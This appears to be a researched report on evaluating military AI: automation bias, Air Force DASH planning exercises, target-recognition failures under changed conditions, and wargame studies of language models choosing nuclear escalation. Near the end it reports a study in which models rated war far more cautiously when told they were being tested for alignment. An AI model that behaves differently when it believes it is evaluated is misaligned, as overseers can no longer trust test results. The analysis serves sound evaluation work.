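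The participants' own evidence also mattered. The Australian trainees could see the person with the camera and were confident enough in what they saw to disregard the labels. An officer who receives only coordinates and a probability cannot see the target. The studies are therefore compatible with the same officer ignoring a label on a clear video but approving a doubtful target from a database.

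Training against automation bias alone, as governments have promised, could therefore make some decisions worse. The Australian trainees had heard a warning about wrong labels, and a stronger warning would hardly have helped them use the correct ones. The Declaration's wider aim of teaching people a system's capabilities as well as its limitations is better suited to both errors, provided that trainers show people when to accept the system's advice.

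### What a survey leaves out of combat

Lushenko acknowledges that his survey could not reproduce the pressures of a crisis, such as anxiety and lack of sleep. The Australian researchers note that real engagements can last for hours, while each of their clips lasted 20 seconds. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course grade. Fatigue usually makes people look for ways to save effort, which suggests more automation bias in combat than in a survey. Fear of killing a civilian could reduce it, but none of these experiments measured either effect.

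Surveys also test people one at a time, although armies make decisions through a chain of command. Kahn and colleagues point out that a procedure may instruct soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Soldiers who follow it will approve bad targets even if they have no automation bias, and training them individually will not help. A commander who demands more targets by morning could have the same effect, as could fear of blame if officers have to justify every refusal but no approval. Requiring them to justify only approvals would encourage them to refuse good advice.

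Participants in these studies also used each system for less than an hour, so they could not become the experienced handlers Wood describes. Over weeks of use, officers might learn where the truck program fails at night, or see it succeed so often that they stop checking. They might also never find out which strikes hit the wrong target.

The Israeli replica could help answer some of these questions. Researchers could set the share of wrong targets, attribute the same evidence to software in some cases and to an intelligence officer in others, and test a unit near the end of a night shift. They would then count wrong strikes approved and correct strikes refused, and check whether anyone noticed a target that the software had missed. Armies could run similar tests during exercises by mixing cases with known answers into the day's recommendations, without telling the officers which ones they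 were.

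## Air Force exercises that compared AI tools with human planners

In April 2025 the US Air Force began a series of exercises called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each one, programmers spend up to two weeks building AI planning tools, and military personnel try them in a simulated battle. DASH is the fullest public test of AI tools against human planners. Armed forces publish little in this field, and *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) notes that secrecy makes it hard to assess how mature such systems are. But the Air Force holds DASH at an unclassified site in Las Vegas so that companies and allies can take part, and its officers have discussed the results fairly openly.

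### What a battle manager decides

Most participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. When ordered to destroy a target, a battle manager has to work out how to do it. Captain Steven Mohan explained in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that a complicated target can require a weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link. The battle manager must also consider the weather, the risk to civilians and which friendly forces are available.

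The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025). Each of the three DASH events in 2025 covered one decision. Suppose an officer has confirmed that the truck beside the barn is a launcher. DASH-1 covered "perceive actionable entity", which means deciding what the force can, may and should do about the launcher. DASH-2 covered "match effectors", which means picking the best weapon system, such as a bomber with a guided bomb. DASH-3 covered "generate battle courses of action", which adds the rest of the plan, such as the route, the refuelling and the jamming of nearby radars.

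A viable plan is, roughly, one that would work, so the aircraft must have enough fuel to reach the target, arrive in time and carry a weapon that suits the conditions. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, by the Air Force public affairs writer Deb Henley, lists risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route among the factors the DASH-3 tools considered. The Air Force counted plans as "viable and tactically valid", but its published accounts neither define the phrase nor identify who judged the plans. This leaves some doubt about every score in the series. Any judge would reject a plan in which the aircraft run out of fuel, but two experienced officers could easily disagree about a risky route. A judge who knows that software wrote a plan may also score it more harshly or more leniently.

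### DASH-1 and the order of the runs

In DASH-1, American and Canadian battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the teams decided seven times as fast with the new software. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

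The runs with AI came second, so the crews had already practised on a similar battle. Practice is unlikely to make anyone seven times as fast, but it could hide or create a modest difference in accuracy. Even at an equal error rate, software that produces three times as many valid solutions also produces three times as many invalid ones, which someone has to find.

### Eight seconds against sixteen minutes

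DASH-2 took place in July 2025. Six companies and a team of military programmers built tools that ranked the weapons available for each target. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that runs the series, said that an algorithm took roughly eight seconds to generate ten courses of action, while the human crew took 16 minutes to generate three. Those times make the algorithm 120 times as fast. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a figure of about 400 times as fast per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, said the tools were 16 times as fast.

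The U.S. Department of War's official report, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), put the software's accuracy on par with human performance, but Claude told reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon for a target under cloud, which can block the heat that the weapon homes in on.

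Both statements can be true, because a tool can match human accuracy and still make many errors if the humans do too. The Air Force did not publish the human error rate, but it reported that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid. If the crews also scored about 70%, three in ten plans from either source would have been invalid. Ohlund said that a single fix would have raised the company's score above 90%, but this was an estimate, and no second run was reported.

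Two planners with the same error rate can also make very different errors. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025), Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts DASH, explained that some tools gave inaccurate answers because the Air Force had not supplied any weather variables. A human planner would have considered the weather automatically. The cloud mistake is therefore poor evidence that the model was weak, since even an excellent model cannot allow for cloud that is missing from its data. A joint decision should correct this kind of mistake, because the crew has information the tool lacks.

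The crew still has to notice the tool's errors, which Claude described as subtle, and Breaking Defense observed that subtle errors take more expertise to catch. Checking also takes time, which none of the three speed figures includes. If 70% of a tool's plans are viable and a battle manager needs two minutes to check each one, the manager would check 1.4 plans on average to find a good one and would have it about three minutes after the order arrived. That is five times as fast as 16 minutes, rather than 120 times, and close to the seven-fold gain that Henley reported for the teams in DASH-1. A hurried crew could save those three minutes by accepting the first plan, but three in ten of its plans would then fail.

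More options help only if the best ones come first. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 for each problem. At that pace nobody could read all the plans for one problem in the three minutes available, so the share of top-ranked plans that were viable matters most, and the Air Force did not publish it. Mohan also told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes failed to recognise a message. Ranking can't correct that error, because a tool produces no plans for an order it misses.

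### DASH-3 and Colonel Ohlund's caveats

In the DASH-3 exercise in September 2025, six companies and a military team built AI tools to generate whole courses of action, and American, Canadian and British personnel worked on the same kinds of problem. These included planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. Humans typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, which are outputs an AI invents without any basis.

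Ohlund himself gave most of the reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Those reasons are directly relevant to whether the two sides had comparable preparation.

- The organisers deliberately took participants outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare, and they had an hour to solve them.
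- Some participants were junior. One enlisted airman had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
- Participants normally work with classified networks and real performance data. DASH-3 used unclassified stand-ins, because approving new software for the real networks can take months.
- Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing, including spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. People forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure, and the best tools retained all of it.
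- The company with the 97% tool had prepared the briefing for its software. Its staff put the data into a standard form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages.
- The organisers put the human planners under stress on purpose, which had no effect on the software.

The reformatted briefing may be the most important of these. People had organised the 20 pages before the tool used them, so part of the 97% is the result of human preparation. The crews had no comparable help. With the same organised data in a searchable form, they might have forgotten much less. The DASH-3 results therefore do not distinguish skill at planning from the ability to remember a long document. The distinction matters because lookup software is much cheaper and easier to check than planning software.

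The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. If seven tools each produced viable plans 80% of the time and judges scored 20 plans from each, the best score would average about 91% through luck alone. Luck would hardly matter if the judges scored thousands of plans, but the 97% would still describe only one tool. The Air Force has not published how many plans the judges scored in DASH-3 or how the other tools scored.

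The best tool's score still matters, because an air force can buy that tool and copy it to every unit, which it can't do with its best crew. Comparing the best tool with an ordinary crew is therefore close to the choice a buyer faces, provided the tool can repeat its score on new problems and without the company's staff there to tidy the data.

The human score is also not as bad as it looks, because it gives the share of plans that were viable, and a mission needs only one. If a crew drafted three plans, as in DASH-2, and each had an independent 48% chance of being viable, at least one would be viable 86% of the time. One crew's plans probably share flaws, so the true figure would be lower, and the crew would still have to recognise the good plan. But the fair comparison with the tool's first choice is the crew's chance of choosing a viable plan, which depends on judgment that a count of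 viable plans does not measure.

DASH-3 did not settle the weather problem from the previous event. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff announced its effects themselves, for example by declaring an airfield closed. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Finney described weather as a key focus of DASH-3 and as perhaps difficult to code, but Ohlund told Henley that it "wasn't a primary focus". Because the simulation handled weather this way, a score of 97% in it is weak evidence that a tool would now keep infrared weapons away from cloud.

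### Unfamiliar problems are part of war

The Air Force has a good answer to some of these objections. In war, people face problems that nobody has trained for, some are too junior for their jobs, and there is far too much to read. Ohlund has defended the use of problems that cut across the services as "the reality of the future fight". As Breaking Defense pointed out, the AI tools had no staff college training or joint headquarters experience either. They also received the same briefing as the human planners. A person or program that can absorb 20 pages of new facts and use all of them an hour later has a real advantage.

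This answer is convincing for problems that are new to the crew but already described in good data. If an Air Force crew suddenly has to use a Navy destroyer, and somebody has recorded what its missiles can do, DASH-3 is evidence that a tool would help. It is much weaker evidence about problems that are new to everyone. When an enemy brings out an unknown jammer, there is no existing data on it to reformat, and a tool that relies on probabilities estimated before the jammer appeared may keep recommending plans that no longer work.

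Training could also reduce the crews' unfamiliarity with other services' systems. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of those systems. As an example of how a tool could widen his options, he said that when he needs to investigate something, he thinks at once of a reconnaissance aircraft, though a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. A few weeks' training could also teach him to consider a satellite, but DASH did not compare training with the tools.

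### What the results reveal about joint decisions

The Air Force says that a person will always make the final decision, so the most important result is how well crews plan with the tools. The DASH exercises were well suited to measuring this. The final runs of DASH-2 compared crews with and without AI on speed, quantity and quality, but the public figures mostly describe the software rather than how well crews planned with it.

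| Event | Published results for the software alone | Published results for crews using it |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Twice as many problems answered, three times as many valid solutions, errors on par with humans | Decisions seven times as fast |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Recommendations in under ten seconds, 30 times as many options, errors on par with humans | No figures for the quality of decisions |
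| DASH-3, September 2025 | Best tool 97% viable, plans in under a minute | No viability figure |
| MASH, May 2026 | No accuracy figures | One captain's estimate of five or six tasks in the time of one |
| DASH, July 2026 | No figures | No figures |

In Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* (2026), the Air Force research psychologist Elizabeth Frost predicted complementarity, saying that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently". Frost may have data that support this, since her organisation, the 711th Human Performance Wing, studied the crews. But the published results don't support it, and in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, teams usually did worse than the better partner alone. To outperform the best tool from DASH-3, a team would have to exceed 97%.

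That is more feasible than it sounds if the crew only has to filter plans. Suppose a crew reviews 100 plans from this tool, of which 97 are viable, and rejects two of the three bad plans and five of the good ones. Of the 93 that remain, 92 are viable, or about 99%. Rejecting the five good plans does little harm because the tool can produce more in seconds. With the truck program, wrongly rejecting advice is much more harmful, since an officer who wrongly rejects a mark may lose the only warning of a launcher. Rejecting the whole planning tool would still be a serious loss. The War Zone describes a test of AI assistants in fighter jets in which one pilot switched the assistant off because he was convinced it would endanger him.

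Crews in DASH-3 built on the AI's outputs as well as filtering them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave crews a foundation to build on. Crews can correct errors in a draft or introduce new ones, for instance by swapping in an aircraft that lacks the fuel for the route. The joint result of crew and tool would be the viability of the finished plan, whereas the 97% applies to drafts from one tool.

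Henley also reports that participants' trust rose steadily during the event. The Air Force treats this as a success, and it may be one. But the seven tools differed in quality, so calibrated trust would have risen for some and fallen for others. Without data on each tool's accuracy and its users' trust in it, nobody can tell whether the crews were learning which tools deserved trust or just getting used to them.

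The tools also seem most useful where crews are least able to check them. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argued for starting with narrow uses in which operators still have a good intuition of what the results should look like. DASH-3 instead gave people problems outside their experience. An airman who knows nothing about electronic warfare gains most from a tool's jamming plan, but has no intuition that could reveal a bad one. The gap between 97% and 48% therefore partly reflects a lack of training that would also make people worse at catching the tool's mistakes in a joint decision.

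### Three tools in a row

In May 2026 the Air Force ran an experiment called MASH (the M stands for "multi"), which linked the three decisions from the earlier events. One tool recommended what to do about a target, a second matched weapons to it, and a third built the course of action. Different companies made the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Members of the Space Force joined the crews, and developers sat directly behind the crews so they could hear about problems and fix them.

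Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and that with the tool it completed five or six. Henley also quotes Frost in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* on a "remarkable increase in the volume and quality" of the plans that crews submitted in the second week. This is the right thing to measure because the plans came out of the joint process. But Henley gives no numbers, and the crews had practised and the tools had changed by then, so either could explain part of the gain. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions.

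Linking tools makes accuracy more important, because a mistake at one step can spoil the steps after it. If three linked tools are each right 97% of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole chain is right 91% of the time. At 90% each, the chain is right 73% of the time, and at 70%, the score of the DASH-2 tool before its fix, it is right 34% of the time. A battle manager who checks the output between steps could stop an error early, but the process would be somewhat slower. Generating courses of action is one of 13 battle-management decisions, so a complete system would have a longer chain.

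Another DASH event followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. Henley describes scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed during play in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Software measured the baseline runs and the runs with companies' tools as they happened, so crews and developers could see the difference immediately. Frost said the event had shown how a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental resources. The Air Force did not publish the measurements or any workload figures, and it had published neither after DASH-2.

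Workload results would be valuable because a battle manager with a lower workload could use the spare attention either to check plans more closely or to take on five more tasks, as Sochia's team did. A crew that takes on more tasks is as busy as before and has more plans to check, and in laboratory studies busy people depended more on their aids.

### A fairer test

The officers who run DASH might reply that they never meant it as a test. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz told DefenseScoop that people go into a test expecting to pass, whereas his squadron goes in expecting to discover new things. Putting programmers and crews in one room for two weeks seems a sensible way to find out what software the Air Force should buy, and it was useful to discover that weather data was missing. But Ohlund also cited the DASH-3 scores as a sign that AI could make decisions more accurate, and that claim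 has to be tested.

Such a test would have four conditions, each with familiar and unfamiliar problems.

| Condition | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Crew with its usual tools | How well people plan now |
| Crew with tidy, searchable data but no AI planner | How much of the tool's lead comes from memory and data preparation |
| Tool alone | Whether the crew adds anything |
| Crew with the tool | How well a unit would plan if it adopted the tool |

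The familiar problems would be ordinary air operations, with data as close as possible to what crews normally use. If crews did as well as the tool on these problems and worse only on those involving ships and satellites, the Air Force would know where to use the tool and where to spend on training. If the tool did better on both kinds of problem, most of Ohlund's caveats would be much weaker.

Both sides should have the same time to prepare. In DASH-3, the companies worked on their tools for two weeks, and the crews had 20 pages to read. An equal test would also give the crews two weeks, with practice on other services' weapons and on the tool itself, including cases where it fails. The Air Force could then repeat the test with the shorter preparation that units would get in practice. Henley considered it an advantage that the first tools needed minimal training. Army researchers have taken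 user training more seriously. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes software that would let commanders simulate courses of action during live operations, and proposes a training strategy to make AI-generated plans feasible in tactical scenarios.

Each crew would work in all three conditions that involve people, with different problems in each and the order varied between crews, so that practice did not favour the tool. Judges would agree in advance on what makes a plan viable and would mark plans without knowing who or what had written them. For each crew, they would mark the plan it finally chose, and the organisers would measure the time from the order's arrival to the crew's approval. The organisers could also plant wrong answers, such as an infrared weapon under cloud, as in the tests suggested for the Israeli targeting replica. Ohlund wants future events to include ambiguous problems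 with no perfect answer. For these, judges would have to rank plans against each other instead of passing or failing them.

About 20 problems in each condition would be plenty to confirm a gap as large as 48% against 97%, but reliably telling 85% from 90% would take nearly 700 independent decisions in each, by the usual statistical standards. Using the same problems in every condition would reduce that number. Human crews could not make that many decisions in a single two-week event, but the Air Force holds several events a year and already records baseline runs and runs with tools. The machine-only condition would take little extra work, because the Air Force could save the scenarios and run every tool on them again after the event.

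## Tests of AI outside the conditions it was trained for

In the DASH exercises, AI tools used prepared data in a simulation. Units at war will use such tools with messy data, in places the developers never saw. How much those units should trust a tool depends on how its accuracy changes under the new conditions.

Testers can measure how well target recognition software works outside its training conditions by comparing its answers with what was on the ground. Nobody knows the right answer when the task is giving advice in an international crisis, so researchers have compared language models with human experts or with each other.

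### A missile seen from above

A recognition model learns which patterns in its training pictures go with which label. If every picture of a missile launcher was taken from the side by a drone, the model may rely on the missile's long profile, the row of wheels under it and the shape of its shadow. From directly overhead, the wheels disappear and the launcher becomes a narrow rectangle, much like a bus or a hay trailer. The model was never trained to tell such rectangles apart. Snow can cause the same problem by hiding wheels and tracks and changing the background. A soldier who has walked around a launcher can usually work out how it would look from above.

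In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force program that ran into this kind of distribution shift. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a second sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. On the second sensor's data, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

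The 90% figure was the program's confidence in its own answers, not its accuracy before the fall to 25%. Simpson said that it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". The program had done well under the original conditions, but the article gives no score for them, so the size of the fall is unknown. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and any of them could have lowered its accuracy.

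Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. More varied data would be the obvious remedy. Developers of self-driving cars can film more pedestrians, but an air force cannot easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle and in every season. Researchers therefore increasingly generate artificial pictures from real ones. These help only if the artificial overhead view contains the details that matter in a real one, and checking that requires some real overhead pictures.

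### Tanks in the snow

The best-known figures for a system in military use are for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies AI to drone and satellite images. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which the software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. After soldiers confirmed the choice, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The exercise showed that the process from image to launcher worked, but one target is too few to measure the system's accuracy.

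In 2024, Bloomberg published figures comparing the accuracy of soldiers and the Maven software. The Kyiv Independent reports that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven does so about 60% of the time, or 30% in snow. Military Times gives the same overall figures but applies them to objects in general, and says Maven's accuracy drops below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

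In the disagreement model, if errors are independent, a soldier who is right 84% of the time gains from a program that is right 60% of the time only by following its correct advice more than 3.5 times as often as its wrong advice. If the program's accuracy falls to 30% and the soldier's stays at 84%, the required ratio rises above 12, which hardly anyone could achieve. But soldiers presumably also find tanks harder to recognise in snow, and neither report gives their accuracy there. If it fell to 60%, the required ratio would be 3.5 again. Without knowing the soldiers' accuracy in snow, we cannot tell from the drop in the program's accuracy whether it has become less useful to them.

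The published figures do not show how many of Maven's errors were missed tanks and how many were false marks. In Monfort and colleagues' experiment, false marks did more harm than misses.

The figures are also old. In 2026, a guest on PBS cited the two-year-old investigation to criticise the American use of Maven in Iran. A retrained model may do far better by now. Even if the model had stayed the same, its score for identifying tanks in snow would be a poor guide to how well it identifies buildings in Iran. An army would need current scores for each kind of target, terrain and weather, and would need to test soldiers on the same pictures.

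Ukrainian drone companies told Military Times that they always leave the final strike decision to a human operator. This is a sensible response to software that recognizes targets poorly, provided that the operator can see them well enough to overrule it.

### Why the confidence figure stays high

Many recognition models give each possible label a score and then turn the scores into percentages. For a program that chooses between "launcher" and "farm truck", the usual formula is

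confidence in "launcher" = e^L / (e^L + e^T),

where L and T are the two scores and e is about 2.718. If the launcher scores 5.2 and the truck 3.0, the confidence is 90%. Scores of 1.2 and −1.0 also give 90%, although the evidence for either label is much weaker, because the result depends only on the gap between them. Nothing in the formula measures whether the picture resembles those the model learned from. Unless the developers add a label for "neither", a photograph of a bus will come out as a launcher or a farm truck, possibly with high confidence.

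Even a well-built confidence figure depends on where the model was trained. Suppose that in the desert training pictures, 90 of every 100 long dark shapes on wheels were launchers. If a model gives such shapes 90% confidence, that figure is accurate there. In farming country, only 25 of every 100 such shapes are launchers, and the rest are hay trailers. The shapes look the same, so the model still gives them 90% confidence, but it is right only a quarter of the time. Simpson did not explain how the Air Force program arrived at its confidence, though a change of this kind would produce his two numbers. Engineers can correct the percentages with labelled pictures from the new area, but an army lacks these when it first arrives.

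The officer at the screen sees the same box and the same 90% figure in the desert and in farming country. If the unit practised in the desert, the officer correctly learned to trust the figure there. Relying on it as much in farming country is automation bias, although nothing about the officer has changed. A crew can catch a plan that ignores cloud, as some DASH-2 plans did, by looking at the weather. It can't tell that a hay trailer has been wrongly marked as a launcher unless someone has another source of information about it.

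A collapse as large as Simpson's would be easy to detect if anyone checked. Suppose an analyst picks three marks at random and finds out by other means what the objects are. At 25% accuracy, at least two of the three will be wrong 84% of the time. At 90% accuracy, this happens less than 3% of the time. A unit could run this check whenever it moves or the season changes. Smaller declines are harder to detect, since telling 80% from 90% takes about 85 checked marks. In war, the people who approved the targets may never learn what that many of them were.

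### 214 experts and three language models

Language models add a difficulty because they advise on questions that may have no correct answer to check against. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same wargame to 48 teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, and to three OpenAI models. The experts had worked in the military, intelligence, government or universities.

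The game is set in a 2026 crisis in which an American aircraft carrier and its escorts face many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Each team advises the US president. In the first move, the team recommends when the ships may fire and whether they should use a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then uses the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire causes casualties among the Chinese crews. In the second move, the team plans what to do next. There are 21 possible actions over the two moves, and the designers made sure that none was the best choice.

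Each model simulated teams by writing out a discussion among six players and then choosing actions. Lamparth and colleagues compared how often the models and the experts chose each of 21 actions. They found no statistically significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4, and 9 for GPT-4o, the most capable of the three. These counts somewhat overstate how closely the models matched the experts, because 48 teams are too few to reveal small differences.

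All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon, though only for automated targeting. After the misfire, all three favoured a surge in arms production. The models therefore leaned towards caution on some choices and escalation on others, which a single score for aggressiveness would hide.

The discussions were the part of the simulation least like human play. Simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to argue more, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the actions. An army that replaced a group of officers with simulated ones would lose the disagreement that makes their discussions useful. The models tested are now several generations old,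 and Lamparth and colleagues expected better ones to argue more convincingly.

### Newer models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported a tournament between much stronger models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

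At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) instead gives 95% as the figure for nuclear threats. The paper reports 95% both for tactical use and for games in which the two sides threatened each other. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, which a random "accident" built into the game raised to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent.

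GPT-5.2 played very differently when a game had a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It crossed the threshold to tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so their storylines may account for some of the difference.

All the players in the tournament were models, so these results don't show whether officers under the same rules would have been more restrained. The rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory won the game outright. Nuclear fighting also wore down both sides' forces, but a player who wanted to win had good reason to escalate further than the opponent and little reason to concede.

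The roles may also have affected the models' behavior, since the briefing described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Payne answers that the models kept their distinctive habits whichever leader they played. This is good evidence that the models differ from each other, but it does not show how far the game pushed all of them in the same direction.

### The model, the prompt or the game

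Two later studies also tested GPT-5.2, so its behavior can be compared across different games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models expert-written scenarios in which the decision-makers are real countries. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a board game about an invented resource, in which only one side has nuclear weapons and launching them guarantees victory.

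| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Single decisions in realistic crises | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Long crisis, no deadline | Tactical nuclear use in 17% of games |
| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | Tactical nuclear use in 100% of games |
| Touchent | Final move against an enemy who cannot retaliate | Launch in 93–100% of runs |

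Part of the contrast arises because a model makes many decisions in each game. A model that chose nuclear use in 2% of independent decisions would do so at least once in a third of 20-turn games. But this cannot explain a range from under 2% to nearly 100%, and most of the remaining difference must come from the games' situations and rules. Headlines that models "like" nuclear weapons, or avoid them, therefore largely describe how models behaved in one particular game.

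The wording of a prompt can also change a model's decision. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 two English prompts that differed only in whether they told it to reason in English or in Japanese. In a scenario where its side was already winning, the model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With neither instruction, it launched in 40% of runs, so telling it to reason in English more than doubled the rate. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language.

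Training must also account for some of the differences, since models diverge even when the game and the wording are the same. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest that models escalate partly because of the writing they learn from. The classic texts of nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and models see little about how to back down or accept defeat. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require training models on different texts and comparing them.

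The most troubling result for someone who wants advice may be how often the same model gives different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed on just 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asks only once would see no sign that asking again might produce a different answer.

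Telling a model that it is being tested is a change of conditions that can alter its answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, given forecasts of success, public support, casualties and cost. Adding one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values cut the average rating from about 21 to 7. The chance of success affected the ratings most for 17 of the 20 models without that sentence, but civilian casualties became the most important factor for 12 models when it was added.

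An army that evaluates a model with questions that look like a safety test may be measuring behaviour it will not get in a command post. This is another distribution shift, between the test and the work, and the remedy is to test with the prompts and documents that the staff will really use. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and a real test would seldom be as obvious as the one in the study.

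### Whether a model should agree with the experts

Lamparth and colleagues used agreement with experts as their standard for judging models, but their results give a reason to doubt that standard. The briefing described the AI weapon as accurate to some teams and inaccurate to others, and it also varied how well the crew had trained with the weapon. Neither change made a detectable difference to what the experts recommended, although these are two of the facts that should matter most in deciding whether to use such a weapon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched the experts in this lack of response.

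Agreement scores also have to be compared with chance. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) ran six models through four crisis exercises that groups of American graduate students had already played. The models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second. The second-round agreement was hardly better than chance, since each choice had three to six options and picking at random would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time.

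A second group of students might have agreed with the first no more often than the AI did. Where experts or students disagree among themselves, a model's low agreement score may only mean that the question is open. Solopova and colleagues stress that agreement does not measure the quality of a decision.

Agreement with people is the right standard if the model is meant to stand in for them, for example by filling empty seats in a wargame. Agreement can be a drawback in an adviser, because Steyvers and colleagues found that a model adds more when its mistakes differ from the user's. Disagreement alone does not make a model useful, since a model that chose at random would also disagree often.

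Some tests of an AI's advice work even when no one knows the right answer. The advice should stay the same when only the order of the options changes, and it should change when the weapon involved becomes less accurate. Other parts of a recommendation can be checked against facts, such as whether the aircraft have enough fuel or whether a forecast comes true. A model could pass all of these tests and still give bad political advice, but one that failed them would be hard to use safely.

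### Training models on military doctrine

Further training might help general models if they do badly on military questions because they were trained on too little military writing. US Army analysts tried this after a general model they used in a 2022 experiment handled Army jargon poorly. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes how they collected more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications and used them to train three generations of a model called TRACLM. For the third generation, they turned the publications into about 500,000 questions and answers.

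Ruiz and Sell report that each generation did better on Army tasks than the one before. But each also started from a newer general model, and the second was more than twice the size of the first. Doctrine, training methods and the starting model all improved together. Comparing each adapted model with the general model it started from would show what the doctrine contributed.

In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on about 8,000 American military and government documents and ten years of defence news. They report strong results on defence questions with little loss of general ability. They tested the model on passages kept out of the training data, so it could not simply have memorised the answers. But the passages came from the same kinds of manual and news report as the training data. The test therefore shows that the model learned the language and content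 of American doctrine under conditions close to those it was trained for.

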